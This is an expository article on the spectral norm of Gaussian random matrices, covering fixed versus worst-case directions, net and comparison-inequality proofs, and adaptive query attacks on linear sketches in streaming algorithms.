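# The spectral norm of Gaussian random matrices and its use in bounding worst-case perturbations

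## What the spectral norm measures, and why the worst direction differs from a typical one

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix lengthens any vector. It therefore limits how much a small change to the input of a linear map can change the output. An input change of length 0.01 can move the output by at most 0.01 times the spectral norm, even if an adversary inspects the matrix and picks the change that moves the output furthest. When the entries of the matrix are random draws from a normal distribution, probability theory closely predicts the spectral norm from the number of rows and columns. It also predicts how far the matrix stretches a vector chosen without looking at the matrix. The two predictions differ by a few per cent in some cases and by a factor of thirty or more in others.

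### Vectors, matrices and singular values

A vector x in n dimensions is a list of n numbers x₁, …, xₙ. Its length is ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + … + xₙ²), which extends the Pythagorean theorem to n dimensions. A vector of length 1 represents a direction. A matrix A with m rows and n columns turns x into a vector Ax of m numbers. Row i of A holds the weights for the i-th output, which is the sum Aᵢ₁x₁ + … + Aᵢₙxₙ.

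Matrices usually stretch some directions more than others. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) sends (1, 0) to (3, 4) and (0, 1) to (0, 5), stretching both by a factor of 5. It sends (1, 1) to (3, 9), a stretch by a factor of √45, or about 6.7, and (1, −1) to (3, −1), a stretch by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. These last two are the largest and smallest stretch factors over all directions. The spectral norm is the largest, about 6.7, which checking only the first two inputs would miss.

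The numbers 6.7 and 2.2 are the singular values of this matrix. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, … and a matching set of perpendicular output directions u₁, u₂, …, such that Avᵢ = sᵢuᵢ for some numbers s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Those numbers are the singular values. Vershynin (2025), in *High-Dimensional Probability*, describes the geometry as a stretch along perpendicular axes followed by a rotation, so that the matrix turns a sphere into an ellipsoid. For any direction x, the square of ‖Ax‖ is a weighted average of the squared singular values, with weights that depend on how x lines up with each vᵢ. An average cannot exceed its largest term, and x = v₁ puts all the weight on that term. Hence

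‖A‖ = max ‖Ax‖ over all directions x = s₁,

where ‖A‖ denotes the spectral norm. Many authors call it the operator norm.

Equivalently, ‖A‖ is the largest value of uᵀAv over input directions v and output directions u. Here uᵀAv is the inner product of u with Av, the sum of the products of their matching entries. For a given v, it is greatest when u points the same way as Av, and it then equals the length of Av, so maximising over u as well as v still gives ‖A‖. This form is useful because, for fixed u and v, uᵀAv is linear in the entries of A and so is much easier to handle than the length of Av, which involves a square root.

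The spectral norm of A is also the Lipschitz constant of the map x ↦ Ax, which is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over all pairs of inputs. Since Ax − Ay = A(x − y), the ratio for a pair x, y is the factor by which A stretches x − y, and the largest such factor is s₁. From any input, a perturbation of length ε therefore moves the output by at most ε‖A‖, and the perturbation εv₁ moves it by exactly that much.

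For a direction picked at random, the mean squared stretch is the average of the squared singular values, (s₁² + … + sₙ²)/n, with any missing singular values counted as zero. The sum s₁² + … + sₙ² also equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. In the small example, the average is (45 + 5)/2 = 25, so the root-mean-square stretch is 5, compared with a worst case of 6.7. This gap can be much larger in a thousand dimensions than in two.

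### Matrices with random entries

Random matrices arose separately in several fields. Bandeira (2025), in *Random Matrices, Intrinsic Freeness, and Sharp Non-Asymptotic Inequalities*, traces the connection with statistics to the 1920s, when John Wishart studied the covariance matrices of Gaussian samples. In the 1950s the physicist Eugene Wigner wanted the eigenvalues of certain matrices from nuclear physics and realised that he could model these matrices with large random symmetric ones. John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine studied how errors build up when a machine solves a large system of linear equations, in *Numerical inverting of matrices of high order* (1947) and its second part (1951). The key quantity there is the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. According to Edelman and Rao (2005), in *Random matrix theory*, von Neumann's group introduced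 test matrices with independent normal entries in 1946, when a hundred equations counted as a large system. Their rule of thumb was that the condition number of an n×n matrix is below 10n with probability close to 1. Alan Edelman, who worked out its behaviour for large Gaussian matrices in 1988, found a probability nearer 0.8.

The entries of a Gaussian matrix are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Edelman and Rao warn against thinking of such a matrix as a stand-in for "any old matrix", and note that Gaussian matrices become more predictable as they grow.

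A fixed direction is a unit vector v chosen without knowledge of the Gaussian matrix A. The i-th entry of Av is Aᵢ₁v₁ + … + Aᵢₙvₙ, a sum of independent normal variables with fixed weights, so it is normal with mean 0 and variance v₁² + … + vₙ² = 1. The m entries of Av use different rows of A, so they are independent. Av is therefore a standard Gaussian vector.

The distribution of the response to a fixed direction does not depend on the number of inputs n. It is the same for a direction spread evenly over a million inputs as for one concentrated on a single input.

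The squared length of Av is a sum of m terms that each average 1, so it averages m, with a standard deviation of √(2m). Taking the square root gives a length near √m with a standard deviation of only about 0.7, whether m is a hundred or a million. For m = 1000, the length is about 31.6, give or take 0.7. Vershynin calls this the thin shell phenomenon, since nearly all draws of a Gaussian vector fall in a narrow layer around a sphere of radius √m.

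Results of this sort hold "with high probability", meaning that the chance of failure over the random draw of the matrix is small and usually shrinks quickly as the dimensions or the margin of error grow. The calculation above needs v to be fixed before A is drawn, because it treats v₁, …, vₙ as constants. If someone picks v after seeing A, the weights can depend on the entries they multiply, and the sum need not be normal or have variance 1.

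### The worst direction

The worst direction is the one that a given matrix lengthens most, and finding it requires the matrix. For a Gaussian matrix with m rows and n columns, the stretch in the worst direction is about

√m + √n.

Vershynin proves that the average spectral norm is at most √m + √n, and that the probability of the norm exceeding this sum by t is at most 2e^(−ct²) for some positive constant c. For large matrices, the norm is close to this sum. The matrix stretches a unit vector in a fixed direction by about √m and one in the worst direction by about √m + √n, which is 1 + √(n/m) times as much.

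A 1000 × 1000 matrix with independent standard Gaussian entries maps a fixed unit vector to a vector of length about 31.6, and the worst unit vector to one of length about 63.2. An adversary who sees the matrix can therefore make the output about twice as long as somebody who chooses the input without seeing it can. This ratio stays about 2 for larger square matrices.

Now take a single row with n = 1000, so that the output is one number. The matrix is a list g of 1000 normal variables, and the response to v is the inner product of g with v. For a fixed direction, the response is one normal variable, whose average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.8. The worst direction is the row itself, scaled down to length 1, and the response to it is the length of g, about 31.6, so an adversary who chooses this direction gains a factor of about 40.

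In the single-row case, the gain comes mostly from avoiding cancellation. Let the fixed direction put the same weight, 1/√1000 or about 0.03, on each input. The output is then a sum of a thousand small terms, about half of them positive and half negative, which mostly cancel. An adversary who keeps the size of each weight but matches its sign to the corresponding entry of g makes every term positive, which raises the response to about 25. Shifting weight towards the inputs where g is large in magnitude raises it further, to 31.6.

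| Rows × columns | Fixed direction | Worst direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 1,000 | 100 | 131.6 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 31.6 | 63.2 | 2 |
| 100 × 1,000 | 10 | 41.6 | 4.2 |
| 1 × 1,000 | 0.8 | 31.6 | 40 |

The last line differs slightly from the general formula, which would give 1 and 32.6. It uses the mean absolute response, 0.8, instead of the root-mean-square response, 1. With only one row, the bound √m + √n also exceeds the true average spectral norm by about 1.

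A worst-case response that grows like the square root of the dimension may or may not be much larger than the response to a fixed direction. For an n × n matrix, both responses grow like √n, and the worst case is larger by a constant factor of 2. For a scalar output, the worst-case response still grows like √n, but the response to a fixed direction stays of order 1. Going from 1000 inputs to 100,000 therefore leaves the ratio of the two responses unchanged if the number of outputs grows in proportion, and multiplies it by ten if there is still only one output.

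Rescaling the matrix does not change the ratio of the worst-case length to the typical length. In many uses the entries have variance 1/m instead of 1, so the matrix maps a fixed unit vector to a vector of length about 1, and the worst unit vector to one of length about 1 + √(n/m).

At the other extreme, a matrix with many more rows than columns stretches all directions by nearly the same factor. Vershynin also shows that when m is at least n, and n is not too small, the smallest singular value averages at least √m − √n. The 10,000 × 1,000 matrix in the table therefore stretches every direction by a factor between roughly 68 and 132, so an adversary gains comparatively little by choosing the direction.

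### Where the extra √n comes from

The √m comes from the m outputs, and the rest comes from the number of available directions. At most n directions in n dimensions can be mutually perpendicular, and a Gaussian matrix's outputs for perpendicular directions are independent. Testing a single row of 1000 entries on 1000 mutually perpendicular directions is therefore equivalent to drawing 1000 independent normal variables. The largest will be around 3.4 in absolute value, which is more than the typical 0.8 but far less than the worst-case 31.6.

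Nearly perpendicular directions are far more plentiful. Two random directions in n dimensions have an inner product of about 1/√n in size, or 0.03 when n = 1000, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Vershynin shows that a set of directions can grow exponentially with n while every pair in it has an inner product of at most 0.01. For a single Gaussian row, the correlation between the responses to two directions equals their inner product, so each direction in the set gives the adversary a nearly independent attempt.

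The chance that the response in any one direction exceeds its typical size by t shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2), up to constants in the exponent. Among N directions with nearly independent responses, at least one should exceed its typical size by t as long as N times that chance is not much below 1, which allows t up to about √(2 ln N). This bound grows slowly with N: a thousand directions give t of about 3.7, and a million give about 5.3. But if N grows exponentially with n, its logarithm is proportional to n, and t is of order √n.

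This argument is rough, because the attempts are not truly independent and it gives only the order of magnitude of the excess. The factor of exactly 1 in front of √n comes from the proof of the bound. The argument does explain why the two dimensions play different roles in the formula. The number of rows determines how much the matrix stretches a typical direction, and the number of columns determines how many different directions the adversary can choose from.

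Random testing is therefore a poor way to find the worst direction. A million random directions tried on the 1000 × 1000 matrix would give a largest stretch of about 35, while the true maximum is 63. On the single row, the same million trials would give a largest response of about 5. For any one fixed direction, the chance of a response as large as 31.6 from that row is below 10⁻²¹⁷, although some direction achieves about that much on practically every draw of the matrix. An adversary who knows the matrix can compute the worst direction. One standard method starts from a random vector, multiplies it by A and then by the transpose of A (the matrix with rows and columns exchanged), rescales the result to length 1, and repeats these steps until the vector settles on v₁.

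## Writing the adversary's choice as a maximum over directions

An adversary can exploit the worst direction only if the problem lets them choose after the matrix is drawn. A worst-case bound therefore depends on which quantities are random, what the adversary chooses, whether they choose before or after the random draw, and how large their choice may be. The worst outcome is the maximum of some expression over the adversary's options, and when the limit is on Euclidean length, that maximum is a spectral norm.

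For the single Gaussian row with 1000 entries, choosing the input after seeing the row, rather than before, multiplies the typical response by about 40.

### Two reductions to the spectral norm

The first reduction is the Lipschitz bound for a linear map A. If the adversary adds a perturbation δ of length at most ε to an input x, the change in the output is

A(x + δ) − Ax = Ax + Aδ − Ax = Aδ.

The input x cancels, so the same bound will serve for every input. With v = δ/‖δ‖ for the direction of δ,

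‖Aδ‖ = ‖δ‖ · ‖Av‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ · ‖A‖ ≤ ε‖A‖.

The adversary reaches this limit with δ = εv₁, where v₁ is the worst direction.

This derivation holds for any matrix, random or not. Probability is needed only to replace ‖A‖ with a prediction such as √m + √n.

The second reduction concerns noise in the map itself. Let M be a fixed matrix, and let G be a matrix of Gaussian noise that someone adds to it, or that creeps in through imprecise storage. For an input x of length at most B,

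(M + G)x − Mx = Gx, and ‖Gx‖ ≤ ‖G‖ · ‖x‖ ≤ B‖G‖.

This time M cancels, so the error does not depend on the size of the intended map. The bound holds for all inputs of length at most B at once, including one that an adversary chose after studying G. A 1000 × 1000 matrix G whose entries have standard deviation 0.01 has a spectral norm of about 0.63. For inputs of length 10, the worst error is about 6.3, compared with about 3.2 for an input chosen independently of G.

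The two effects can occur together. If the map carries noise and the adversary also perturbs the input, the total change is

(M + G)(x + δ) − Mx = Gx + Mδ + Gδ,

and its length is at most B‖G‖ + ε‖M‖ + ε‖G‖, because the length of a sum never exceeds the sum of the lengths. This bound can be loose. Reaching it would require one choice of x and δ to achieve all three maxima with the outputs pointing the same way, and the worst directions of M and G usually differ.

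In some applications, the change relative to the output, ‖Aδ‖/‖Ax‖, matters, and the adversary may also choose x. If s₁ and sₙ are the largest and smallest singular values of A, then ‖Aδ‖ is at most s₁‖δ‖ and ‖Ax‖ is at least sₙ‖x‖. The relative change in the output is thus at most s₁/sₙ times the relative change in the input. This ratio, the condition number, is about 1.9 for a Gaussian matrix with 10,000 rows and 1,000 columns, so a 1 per cent change to the input changes the output by at most about 1.9 per cent. A matrix with fewer rows than columns has no such limit, since some nonzero inputs give an output of zero.

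In each case, the method is to isolate the random matrix, identify the vector that multiplies it, and maximise over the vectors the adversary may use. If the adversary is limited by something other than Euclidean length, the maximum is over a different set instead of the sphere of directions. Corrupted labels and errors in an estimated covariance matrix lead to similar maxima.

### Each direction, or all directions at once

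Two statements about a Gaussian matrix A sound alike:

- For each direction v, with high probability, ‖Av‖ is at most √m + t.
- With high probability, for all directions v, ‖Av‖ is at most √m + √n + t.

In the version that begins "for each direction", v is fixed before the matrix is drawn, and the bound fails on a small set of matrices that depends on v. In the version that ends "for all directions", a single set of bad matrices covers the whole sphere, so if the drawn matrix is outside that set, the bound holds for every v.

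Similarly, any given lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, but it is not almost certain that every ticket will lose. Someone who could buy a ticket after seeing the winning number would always win.

The single Gaussian row behaves the same way, so only a bound that holds for all directions helps against an adversary who has seen the row.

A finite list of directions fixed before the draw is an intermediate case. The probability that at least one of N events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). A list of a million directions therefore raises the failure probability by a factor of at most a million, and a slightly larger t makes up for that. The sphere contains infinitely many directions, so the union bound alone gives no useful result.

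Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, state how many rows a Gaussian matrix needs to preserve squared lengths to within a factor of 1 ± ε, with failure probability p. If the matrix has m rows and its entries have variance 1/m, then m must be of order log(1/p)/ε² for one fixed vector, and of order (d + log(1/p))/ε² for all vectors in a d-dimensional subspace at once. With d = 1000 and p equal to one in a million, log(1/p) is about 14, so the guarantee for the whole subspace needs roughly seventy times as many rows, if the constants in the two formulas are similar.

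The gap also appears in compressed sensing, which recovers a vector with few large entries from a small number of linear measurements. Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, contrast its "for each" and "for all" models. With few measurements, the guarantee on recovery error is necessarily weaker when one matrix must work for all vectors. Their example is a vector with one entry of √n and all others equal to 1 or −1. For n = 10,000, the large entry is 100, and answering with the all-zero vector gives an error of about 141. With a tolerance of 0.1, the "for each" guarantee allows an error of about 110, which excludes that answer. The "for all" guarantee allows an error of about 1000, so an answer could miss the large entry completely and still satisfy it.

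### When the matrix and the vector depend on each other

The most common mistake is to apply a fixed-direction bound to a vector that someone chose with knowledge of the matrix. Woodruff and Zhou give a simple example from a method for estimating lengths with very little memory. The method draws a list s of n random signs, each +1 or −1, and stores only the inner product of s with the data vector x. The square of this inner product equals ‖x‖² on average if s is independent of x. But if every sign in s matches the sign of the corresponding entry of x, no terms in the inner product cancel. For a vector x of a thousand entries, each 1 or −1, the estimate is then 1,000,000, while the correct value is 1,000.

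A uniform bound corrects this mistake because it holds for every vector, however it was chosen. The matrix must still have independent Gaussian entries when considered without reference to the vector, so the bound does not correct for someone selecting or altering the matrix in light of the data.

Suppose an analyst draws a 10,000 × 1,000 Gaussian matrix and keeps the 100 rows whose first entries are largest in absolute value. The resulting 100 × 1,000 matrix is no longer Gaussian. Its first column has a length of about 29, compared with about 10 without the selection. The guarantee for a fixed direction fails for (1, 0, …, 0), even though that direction was fixed all along, because the choice of matrix depended on it. The spectral norm also rises, from about 41.6 to about 44.5.

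One remedy is to draw 100 new rows after settling the selection rule. These rows are independent of the rule, so the usual prediction of 41.6 applies again. Splitting a data set in two also works, with one half used to make choices and the other for the final calculation.

The other remedy is a union bound over every case that the dependence could have produced. There are roughly 10²⁴² ways to choose 100 rows from 10,000. For any one choice fixed in advance, the chance that the spectral norm exceeds 41.6 by more than t is at most e^(−t²/2). With t = 34, multiplying this chance by 10²⁴² gives about one in a billion. So, except with that probability, the spectral norm is at most about 76 for every selection of 100 rows, however the analyst chose them. This is nearly twice the bound for a fresh draw, but well below the 131.6 that the norm of the full matrix would give.

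Woodruff and Zhou describe a use of this remedy for data that arrive as a stream of additions to a vector. An algorithm keeps a short summary and reports the vector's length, rounded to within a factor of 2, and the source of the data may react to these reports. Additions can only increase the length, so the rounded report changes only about log n times. If the source sees only these reports, it can branch only when they change, so there are few enough possible streams for a union bound, and the algorithm needs only a logarithmic factor more memory. The argument fails if the stream also contains deletions, because the source can then make the length rise and fall any number of times.

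### A matrix with fewer rows than columns

In compression, the upper bound holds against an adversary who knows the matrix, but the corresponding lower bound does not. A Gaussian matrix with 100 rows, 1,000 columns and entries of variance 1/100 turns a list of 1,000 numbers into a list of 100, which computer scientists call a linear sketch. A fixed vector of length 1 maps to a vector of length 1, give or take 0.07, so the length of the sketch is a good estimate of the length of the original.

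For an adversary who knows the matrix, the upper limit is 1 + √10, or about 4.2, and the lower limit is zero. The equation Ax = 0 consists of 100 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns, so its solutions, the kernel of A, form a subspace of at least 900 dimensions. An adversary can find a nonzero solution by elimination and scale it to any length, and its sketch will still be zero. Vershynin notes that a matrix can preserve all lengths exactly only if it has at least as many rows as columns.

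A vector chosen without knowledge of A almost never comes near the kernel. It was an open question whether keeping A secret would protect users of sketches from an adaptive adversary, who can submit vectors, see their estimated lengths, and base each query on the answers to earlier ones.

Suppose the system simply reports ‖Ax‖². Woodruff and Zhou give an attack that needs a number of queries proportional to the number of rows m. The attacker takes a vector x of random signs and queries x, each unit vector eᵢ (with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere), and each sum x + eᵢ. The combination

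yᵢ = ½(‖A(x + eᵢ)‖² − ‖Ax‖² − ‖Aeᵢ‖²)

equals the inner product of Ax with Aeᵢ. Putting all the yᵢ together gives the vector y = AᵀAx, where Aᵀ is the transpose of A. This is one step of the standard method for computing the worst direction, carried out without ever seeing the matrix. For the 100 × 1,000 example, it takes 2,001 queries, and A stretches the resulting y by a factor of about 3.5, most of the way to the maximum of 4.2. For matrices in general, the attacker may need one further query, x + y, to force the error.

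Woodruff and Zhou also prove that no attack on a Gaussian sketch can do much better. To find a vector whose estimated length is wrong by a factor of 2 with probability at least 9/10, an attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to m, even if they see the whole sketch Ax each time. The proof uses both kinds of bound. After t queries, the attacker knows how A acts on a subspace of at most t dimensions and nothing about how it acts on vectors perpendicular to that subspace. Any new query is the sum of a part inside the subspace and a part perpendicular to it. On the subspace, A behaves like a Gaussian matrix with m rows and t columns. If t is a small fraction of m, A approximately preserves all lengths there, so the attacker's knowledge does not help. A's action on the perpendicular part is still random and independent of that part, so the fixed-direction bound applies. The inner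 product of the two parts' images is close to zero, and the estimate stays accurate.

### Attacks on every linear sketch

A system might hide the matrix better by rounding its answers, adding noise or computing something other than ‖Ax‖². Hardt and Woodruff proved that these measures cannot protect a fixed linear sketch indefinitely. Their attacker asks only whether a vector has length at most 1 or at least B, and either answer is acceptable for lengths in between. For any sketch with up to n − O(log(nB)) rows, which is almost no compression, the attacker can find a distribution of inputs on which the answers are wrong with constant probability, using a number of queries polynomial in the number of rows and B.

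The attack learns the row space of A, the set of all combinations of its rows. The sketch of a vector depends only on the part that lies in this space. The attacker sends random Gaussian vectors and keeps those that receive the answer "long". Vectors that lean towards the row space look longer than they are, so the kept vectors lean that way slightly more than average. The attacker stacks them as the rows of a new matrix and computes its worst direction, which combines many slight biases into one vector lying almost entirely in the row space. The attacker avoids that vector in later queries and repeats the process until only a few dimensions of the row space remain unknown. The system's answers then no longer reliably distinguish long vectors from short ones.

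*A Strong Separation for Adversarially Robust ℓ₀ Estimation for Linear Sketches* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extended this result by giving the first adaptive attack on linear sketches that estimate the number of nonzero entries in an integer vector. This attack also takes polynomially many queries. The original attack on lengths needed real-valued inputs, whereas data streams consist of integers. *Lifting Linear Sketches* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) removed this limitation with an attack that uses integer queries against integer matrices.

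A system that answers each query with a new, independent part of its sketch can withstand a number of adaptive queries roughly proportional to the number of rows m. Methods from differential privacy, which add randomness so that each answer reveals little about the matrix, raise this to about m². *The Cost of Compression* (Ahmadian, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) gives an attack that uses about m² queries, all drawn in advance from one distribution. The attack is guaranteed either to cause many wrong answers or to find an input that defeats the best estimator for that distribution, which may not be the estimator in use.

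Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, removed that loophole. Their attack forces actual errors with m² queries, up to a logarithmic factor, for any fixed matrix with more than 40 times as many columns as rows. It works even if the system knows the matrix, the attack and the distribution of the next query, and changes its answering rule after every query. Each query contains a signal in one coordinate and Gaussian noise in others. Accurate answers are necessarily correlated with the noise in directions that the sketch confuses with the signal. The attacker uses this correlation to shift more noise into those directions, and can continue until the error rate is as close as they like to one half, the rate of random guessing.

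The number of queries needed to break a sketch also depends on the required accuracy. A sketch that estimates squared lengths to within a factor of 1 ± ε needs about 1/ε² rows even without an adversary, and about 1/ε² adaptive queries will break a sketch of that size. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a sketch that withstands about this many queries, so the two limits agree up to logarithmic factors.

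All these attacks rely on the system reusing one fixed linear sketch. *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) avoids them by combining several linear sketches non-linearly. Its algorithm estimates squared lengths in streams with both insertions and deletions, using memory that grows only polylogarithmically with n. This refuted a widely held conjecture that memory must grow in proportion to n. Such algorithms bring in new random numbers as they run, which partly restores the independence that repeated queries destroy. The later work with the 1/ε² sketch cut the memory to about 1/ε² bits, up to logarithmic factors, so an adaptive adversary causes almost no loss of accuracy. The proof has been checked in the proof assistant Lean.

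Drawing a new matrix is not always possible. Hardt and Woodruff point out that a system that has kept only the sketch Ax cannot compute A′x for a new matrix A′, because it no longer has x.

The upper bound ‖Ax‖ ≤ ‖A‖ · ‖x‖ holds under all of these attacks. An attacker who learns the entire matrix can reach the bound but cannot exceed it. In the 100 × 1,000 example, the estimated length can be too large by a factor of at most 4.2, but it can be too small by any factor.

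### Checklist

1. Name the random matrix, its distribution, and the moment of the draw.
2. State what the adversary chooses and the limit on its size, and write the change in the output as the random matrix times a chosen vector.
3. Work out what the adversary knows at the time of choosing, including anything that earlier outputs revealed. If that is nothing about the matrix, use the fixed-direction bound. For a list of vectors written down before the draw, add a union bound over the list. Otherwise, use a bound for all directions.
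4. Check whether anyone selected or altered the matrix after looking at the data. If so, draw a new one or take a union over every matrix that could have resulted.
5. If the argument needs outputs that are not too short, compare the dimensions. With fewer rows than columns, no lower bound can hold for all vectors.

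## Bounding the norm when all entries have the same variance

For fixed unit vectors u and v, uᵀAv is a standard normal variable, because the squares of the weights uᵢvⱼ on the entries of the Gaussian matrix A add up to 1. The spectral norm is the maximum of uᵀAv over all such pairs, so bounding it means bounding the maximum of infinitely many standard normal variables, many of them strongly correlated.

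Multiplying A by a standard basis vector, such as (1, 0, …, 0), gives a column of A, so ‖A‖ is at least the length of any column. A matrix and its transpose have the same norm, so ‖A‖ is also at least the length of any row. The norm is therefore at least about the larger of √m and √n. In the other direction, ‖A‖ is at most the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the mn squared entries. That sum averages mn, so E‖A‖ ≤ √(mn), where E is the average over the draw of the matrix. For a 1000 × 1000 matrix, these crude bounds are about 31.6 and 1000.

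### The net argument

A net is a finite set of directions such that every direction lies within a given distance, called the spacing, of some member of the set. We replace each of the two spheres with a net, work out how much error this introduces, and bound the maximum over the finitely many pairs of directions that remain.

We can build a net of spacing 1/4 on the sphere in n dimensions by starting with any direction and repeatedly adding one that is more than 1/4 away from all those already picked, until no such direction remains. Every direction is then within 1/4 of a picked one, since otherwise we could have added it.

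Balls of radius 1/8 around the picked points do not overlap, because the points lie more than 1/4 apart, and all of these balls fit inside the ball of radius 1 + 1/8 = 9/8 around the origin. Volume in n dimensions is proportional to the nth power of the radius, so N picked points must satisfy N(1/8)ⁿ ≤ (9/8)ⁿ. Hence N ≤ 9ⁿ, which also shows that the procedure stops. With spacing ε in place of 1/4, the same argument gives the bound (1 + 2/ε)ⁿ, as in Vershynin (2010), *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices*.

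For n = 1000, 9ⁿ has 955 digits. Nobody has to list the points, because the proof uses only their number.

Now take a net of spacing 1/4 on the input sphere and another on the output sphere. Let u* and v* be the pair of directions at which u*ᵀAv* = ‖A‖, and let u and v be net points within 1/4 of them. Then

u*ᵀAv* − uᵀAv = u*ᵀA(v* − v) + (u* − u)ᵀAv.

Each term on the right is the response of A to one vector of length 1 and one of length at most 1/4, so each is at most ‖A‖/4. Hence ‖A‖ − uᵀAv ≤ ‖A‖/2, and uᵀAv ≥ ‖A‖/2. Since some pair of net points achieves at least half the norm,

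‖A‖ ≤ 2 · max uᵀAv over the two nets.

Because the unknown ‖A‖ appears on both sides of this calculation, the rounding error multiplies the bound by a factor instead of adding a fixed amount. With spacing ε, the factor is 1/(1 − 2ε), so this version requires ε < 1/2.

What remains is a maximum over N = 9ⁿ · 9ᵐ = 9^(m+n) standard normal variables X₁, …, X_N. They are far from independent, but the next step does not need independence. For any λ > 0,

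e^(λ E max Xᵢ) ≤ E e^(λ max Xᵢ) ≤ E e^(λX₁) + … + E e^(λX_N) = N e^(λ²/2).

The first inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, so its value at an average is at most the average of its values. The second replaces the largest of N positive terms by the sum of all of them, which is the union bound in another form. The final equality uses E e^(λX) = e^(λ²/2) for a standard normal X. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E max Xᵢ ≤ (ln N)/λ + λ/2, and the best choice, λ = √(2 ln N), gives

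E max Xᵢ ≤ √(2 ln N).

Since ln N = (m + n) ln 9 here, the three steps together prove

E‖A‖ ≤ 2√(2(m + n) ln 9).

This is about 4.19√(m + n), or 187 for a 1000 × 1000 matrix. The order of magnitude is right, since √(m + n) is never more than √m + √n. The constant is too large by a factor of about 3 for square matrices and by up to 4.2 when one dimension is much larger than the other.

Reducing the spacing improves the bound only up to a point. *Non-Asymptotic Theory of Random Matrices Lecture 6* (Vershynin and Yang, 2007) uses spacing 1/2, nets of at most 6ⁿ and 6ᵐ points, and a loss factor of 4, which would give a bound of 339 for the square example. A spacing of 0.06 lowers the bound to about 135, but a spacing of 0.01 raises it to 149, because the larger nets increase the bound by more than the smaller rounding loss reduces it.

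No choice of spacing gives a bound of 63, because the union bound adds the full failure probability of every point in the net. Neighbouring points give almost the same response, so including both adds almost nothing to the maximum. A refinement called chaining uses a sequence of ever finer nets and applies the union bound only to the small differences between one net and the next. Vershynin develops it for general random families, where it can improve the order of magnitude of the bound. On the sphere, a single net already gives the right order.

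For a tall matrix, the two-net bound is loose. It gives 440 for a 10,000 × 1,000 matrix, whose norm is about 131. Vershynin gets a better bound by putting a net on the input sphere only and writing ‖Av‖² as a sum of m independent squares. For a fixed v, this sum stays close to m, so the union bound over 9ⁿ directions has to cover only the deviations from m. The resulting bound, √m + C√n for some constant C, has the correct leading term when m is much larger than n. The same argument shows that no direction is stretched by less than √m − C√n.

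### The comparison argument

To obtain the exact constant, one can compare the responses uᵀAv with a second family of normal variables whose maximum is easy to calculate. The tool is the Sudakov–Fernique inequality. Let X₁, …, X_N and Y₁, …, Y_N be two jointly normal families with mean 0. If

E(Xᵢ − Xⱼ)² ≤ E(Yᵢ − Yⱼ)² for every pair i, j,

then E max Xᵢ ≤ E max Yᵢ. In words, the family whose members lie further apart has the larger average maximum. A thousand copies of one normal variable have a maximum that averages 0, since all the copies are equal. A thousand independent ones have a maximum that averages about 3.2.

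David Slepian's original inequality covers families with equal variances, and Vladimir Sudakov and Xavier Fernique removed that restriction. The following proof is from Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), *Mathematics of Data Science*.

The maximum has corners at which it has no derivative, so the proof replaces it with a smooth function,

F(z) = (1/β) ln(e^(βz₁) + … + e^(βz_N)),

which exceeds the true maximum by at most (ln N)/β. Take the two families to be independent of each other, which changes neither average, and blend them:

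Zᵢ(s) = √s Xᵢ + √(1 − s) Yᵢ.

The blend Z(s) equals Y at s = 0 and X at s = 1, so the claim follows if E F(Z(s)) never increases with s.

Differentiating in s produces averages of the form E[Xᵢ f(Z)], where f is a first derivative of F. For jointly normal variables with mean 0, integration by parts turns such an average into a sum over j of E[XᵢZⱼ] times the average of ∂f/∂zⱼ. The result is

d/ds E F(Z(s)) = ½ Σᵢⱼ (E XᵢXⱼ − E YᵢYⱼ) · E[∂²F/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ].

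The first derivatives of F are the weights pᵢ = e^(βzᵢ)/(e^(βz₁) + … + e^(βz_N)), which are positive and add up to 1. The second derivatives are −βpᵢpⱼ for i ≠ j and β(pᵢ − pᵢ²) for i = j. Substituting these, and using the fact that the weights add up to 1 to split the diagonal terms among the pairs, gives

d/ds E F(Z(s)) = (β/4) Σᵢⱼ [E(Xᵢ − Xⱼ)² − E(Yᵢ − Yⱼ)²] · E[pᵢpⱼ].

Every square bracket is at most zero by assumption, so E F(X) ≤ E F(Y). As β → ∞, the error (ln N)/β goes to zero, which proves the inequality.

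To apply it, let X_uv = uᵀAv, and let

Y_uv = g·u + h·v,

where g is a standard Gaussian vector in m dimensions, h is an independent one in n dimensions, and the dot stands for the inner product. In Y the choice of output direction and the choice of input direction make separate contributions, so the two maxima come apart.

The squared differences follow from the independence of the entries. For two pairs (u, v) and (u′, v′),

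E(X_uv − X_u′v′)² = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢvⱼ − u′ᵢv′ⱼ)² = 2 − 2(u·u′)(v·v′),

E(Y_uv − Y_u′v′)² = ‖u − u′‖² + ‖v − v′‖² = 4 − 2u·u′ − 2v·v′.

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves

2 − 2u·u′ − 2v·v′ + 2(u·u′)(v·v′) = 2(1 − u·u′)(1 − v·v′).

The inner product of two unit vectors is at most 1, so neither factor is negative, and the condition of the Sudakov–Fernique inequality holds for every pair. If only one of the two directions changes, one factor is zero and the expected squared difference is the same for X and Y. If both change, it is larger for Y. For example, if u′ is perpendicular to u and v′ to v, it is 2 for X and 4 for Y.

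The inequality was proved for finite families, but u and v range over spheres. We therefore apply it to a finite net on each sphere and let the spacing shrink to zero. The bound on the right does not depend on how many points the nets contain, unlike the bound in the net argument, which grows with every added point.

The maximum of g·u over directions u is the length of g, and the maximum of h·v is the length of h. Therefore

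E‖A‖ ≤ E‖g‖ + E‖h‖ ≤ √m + √n.

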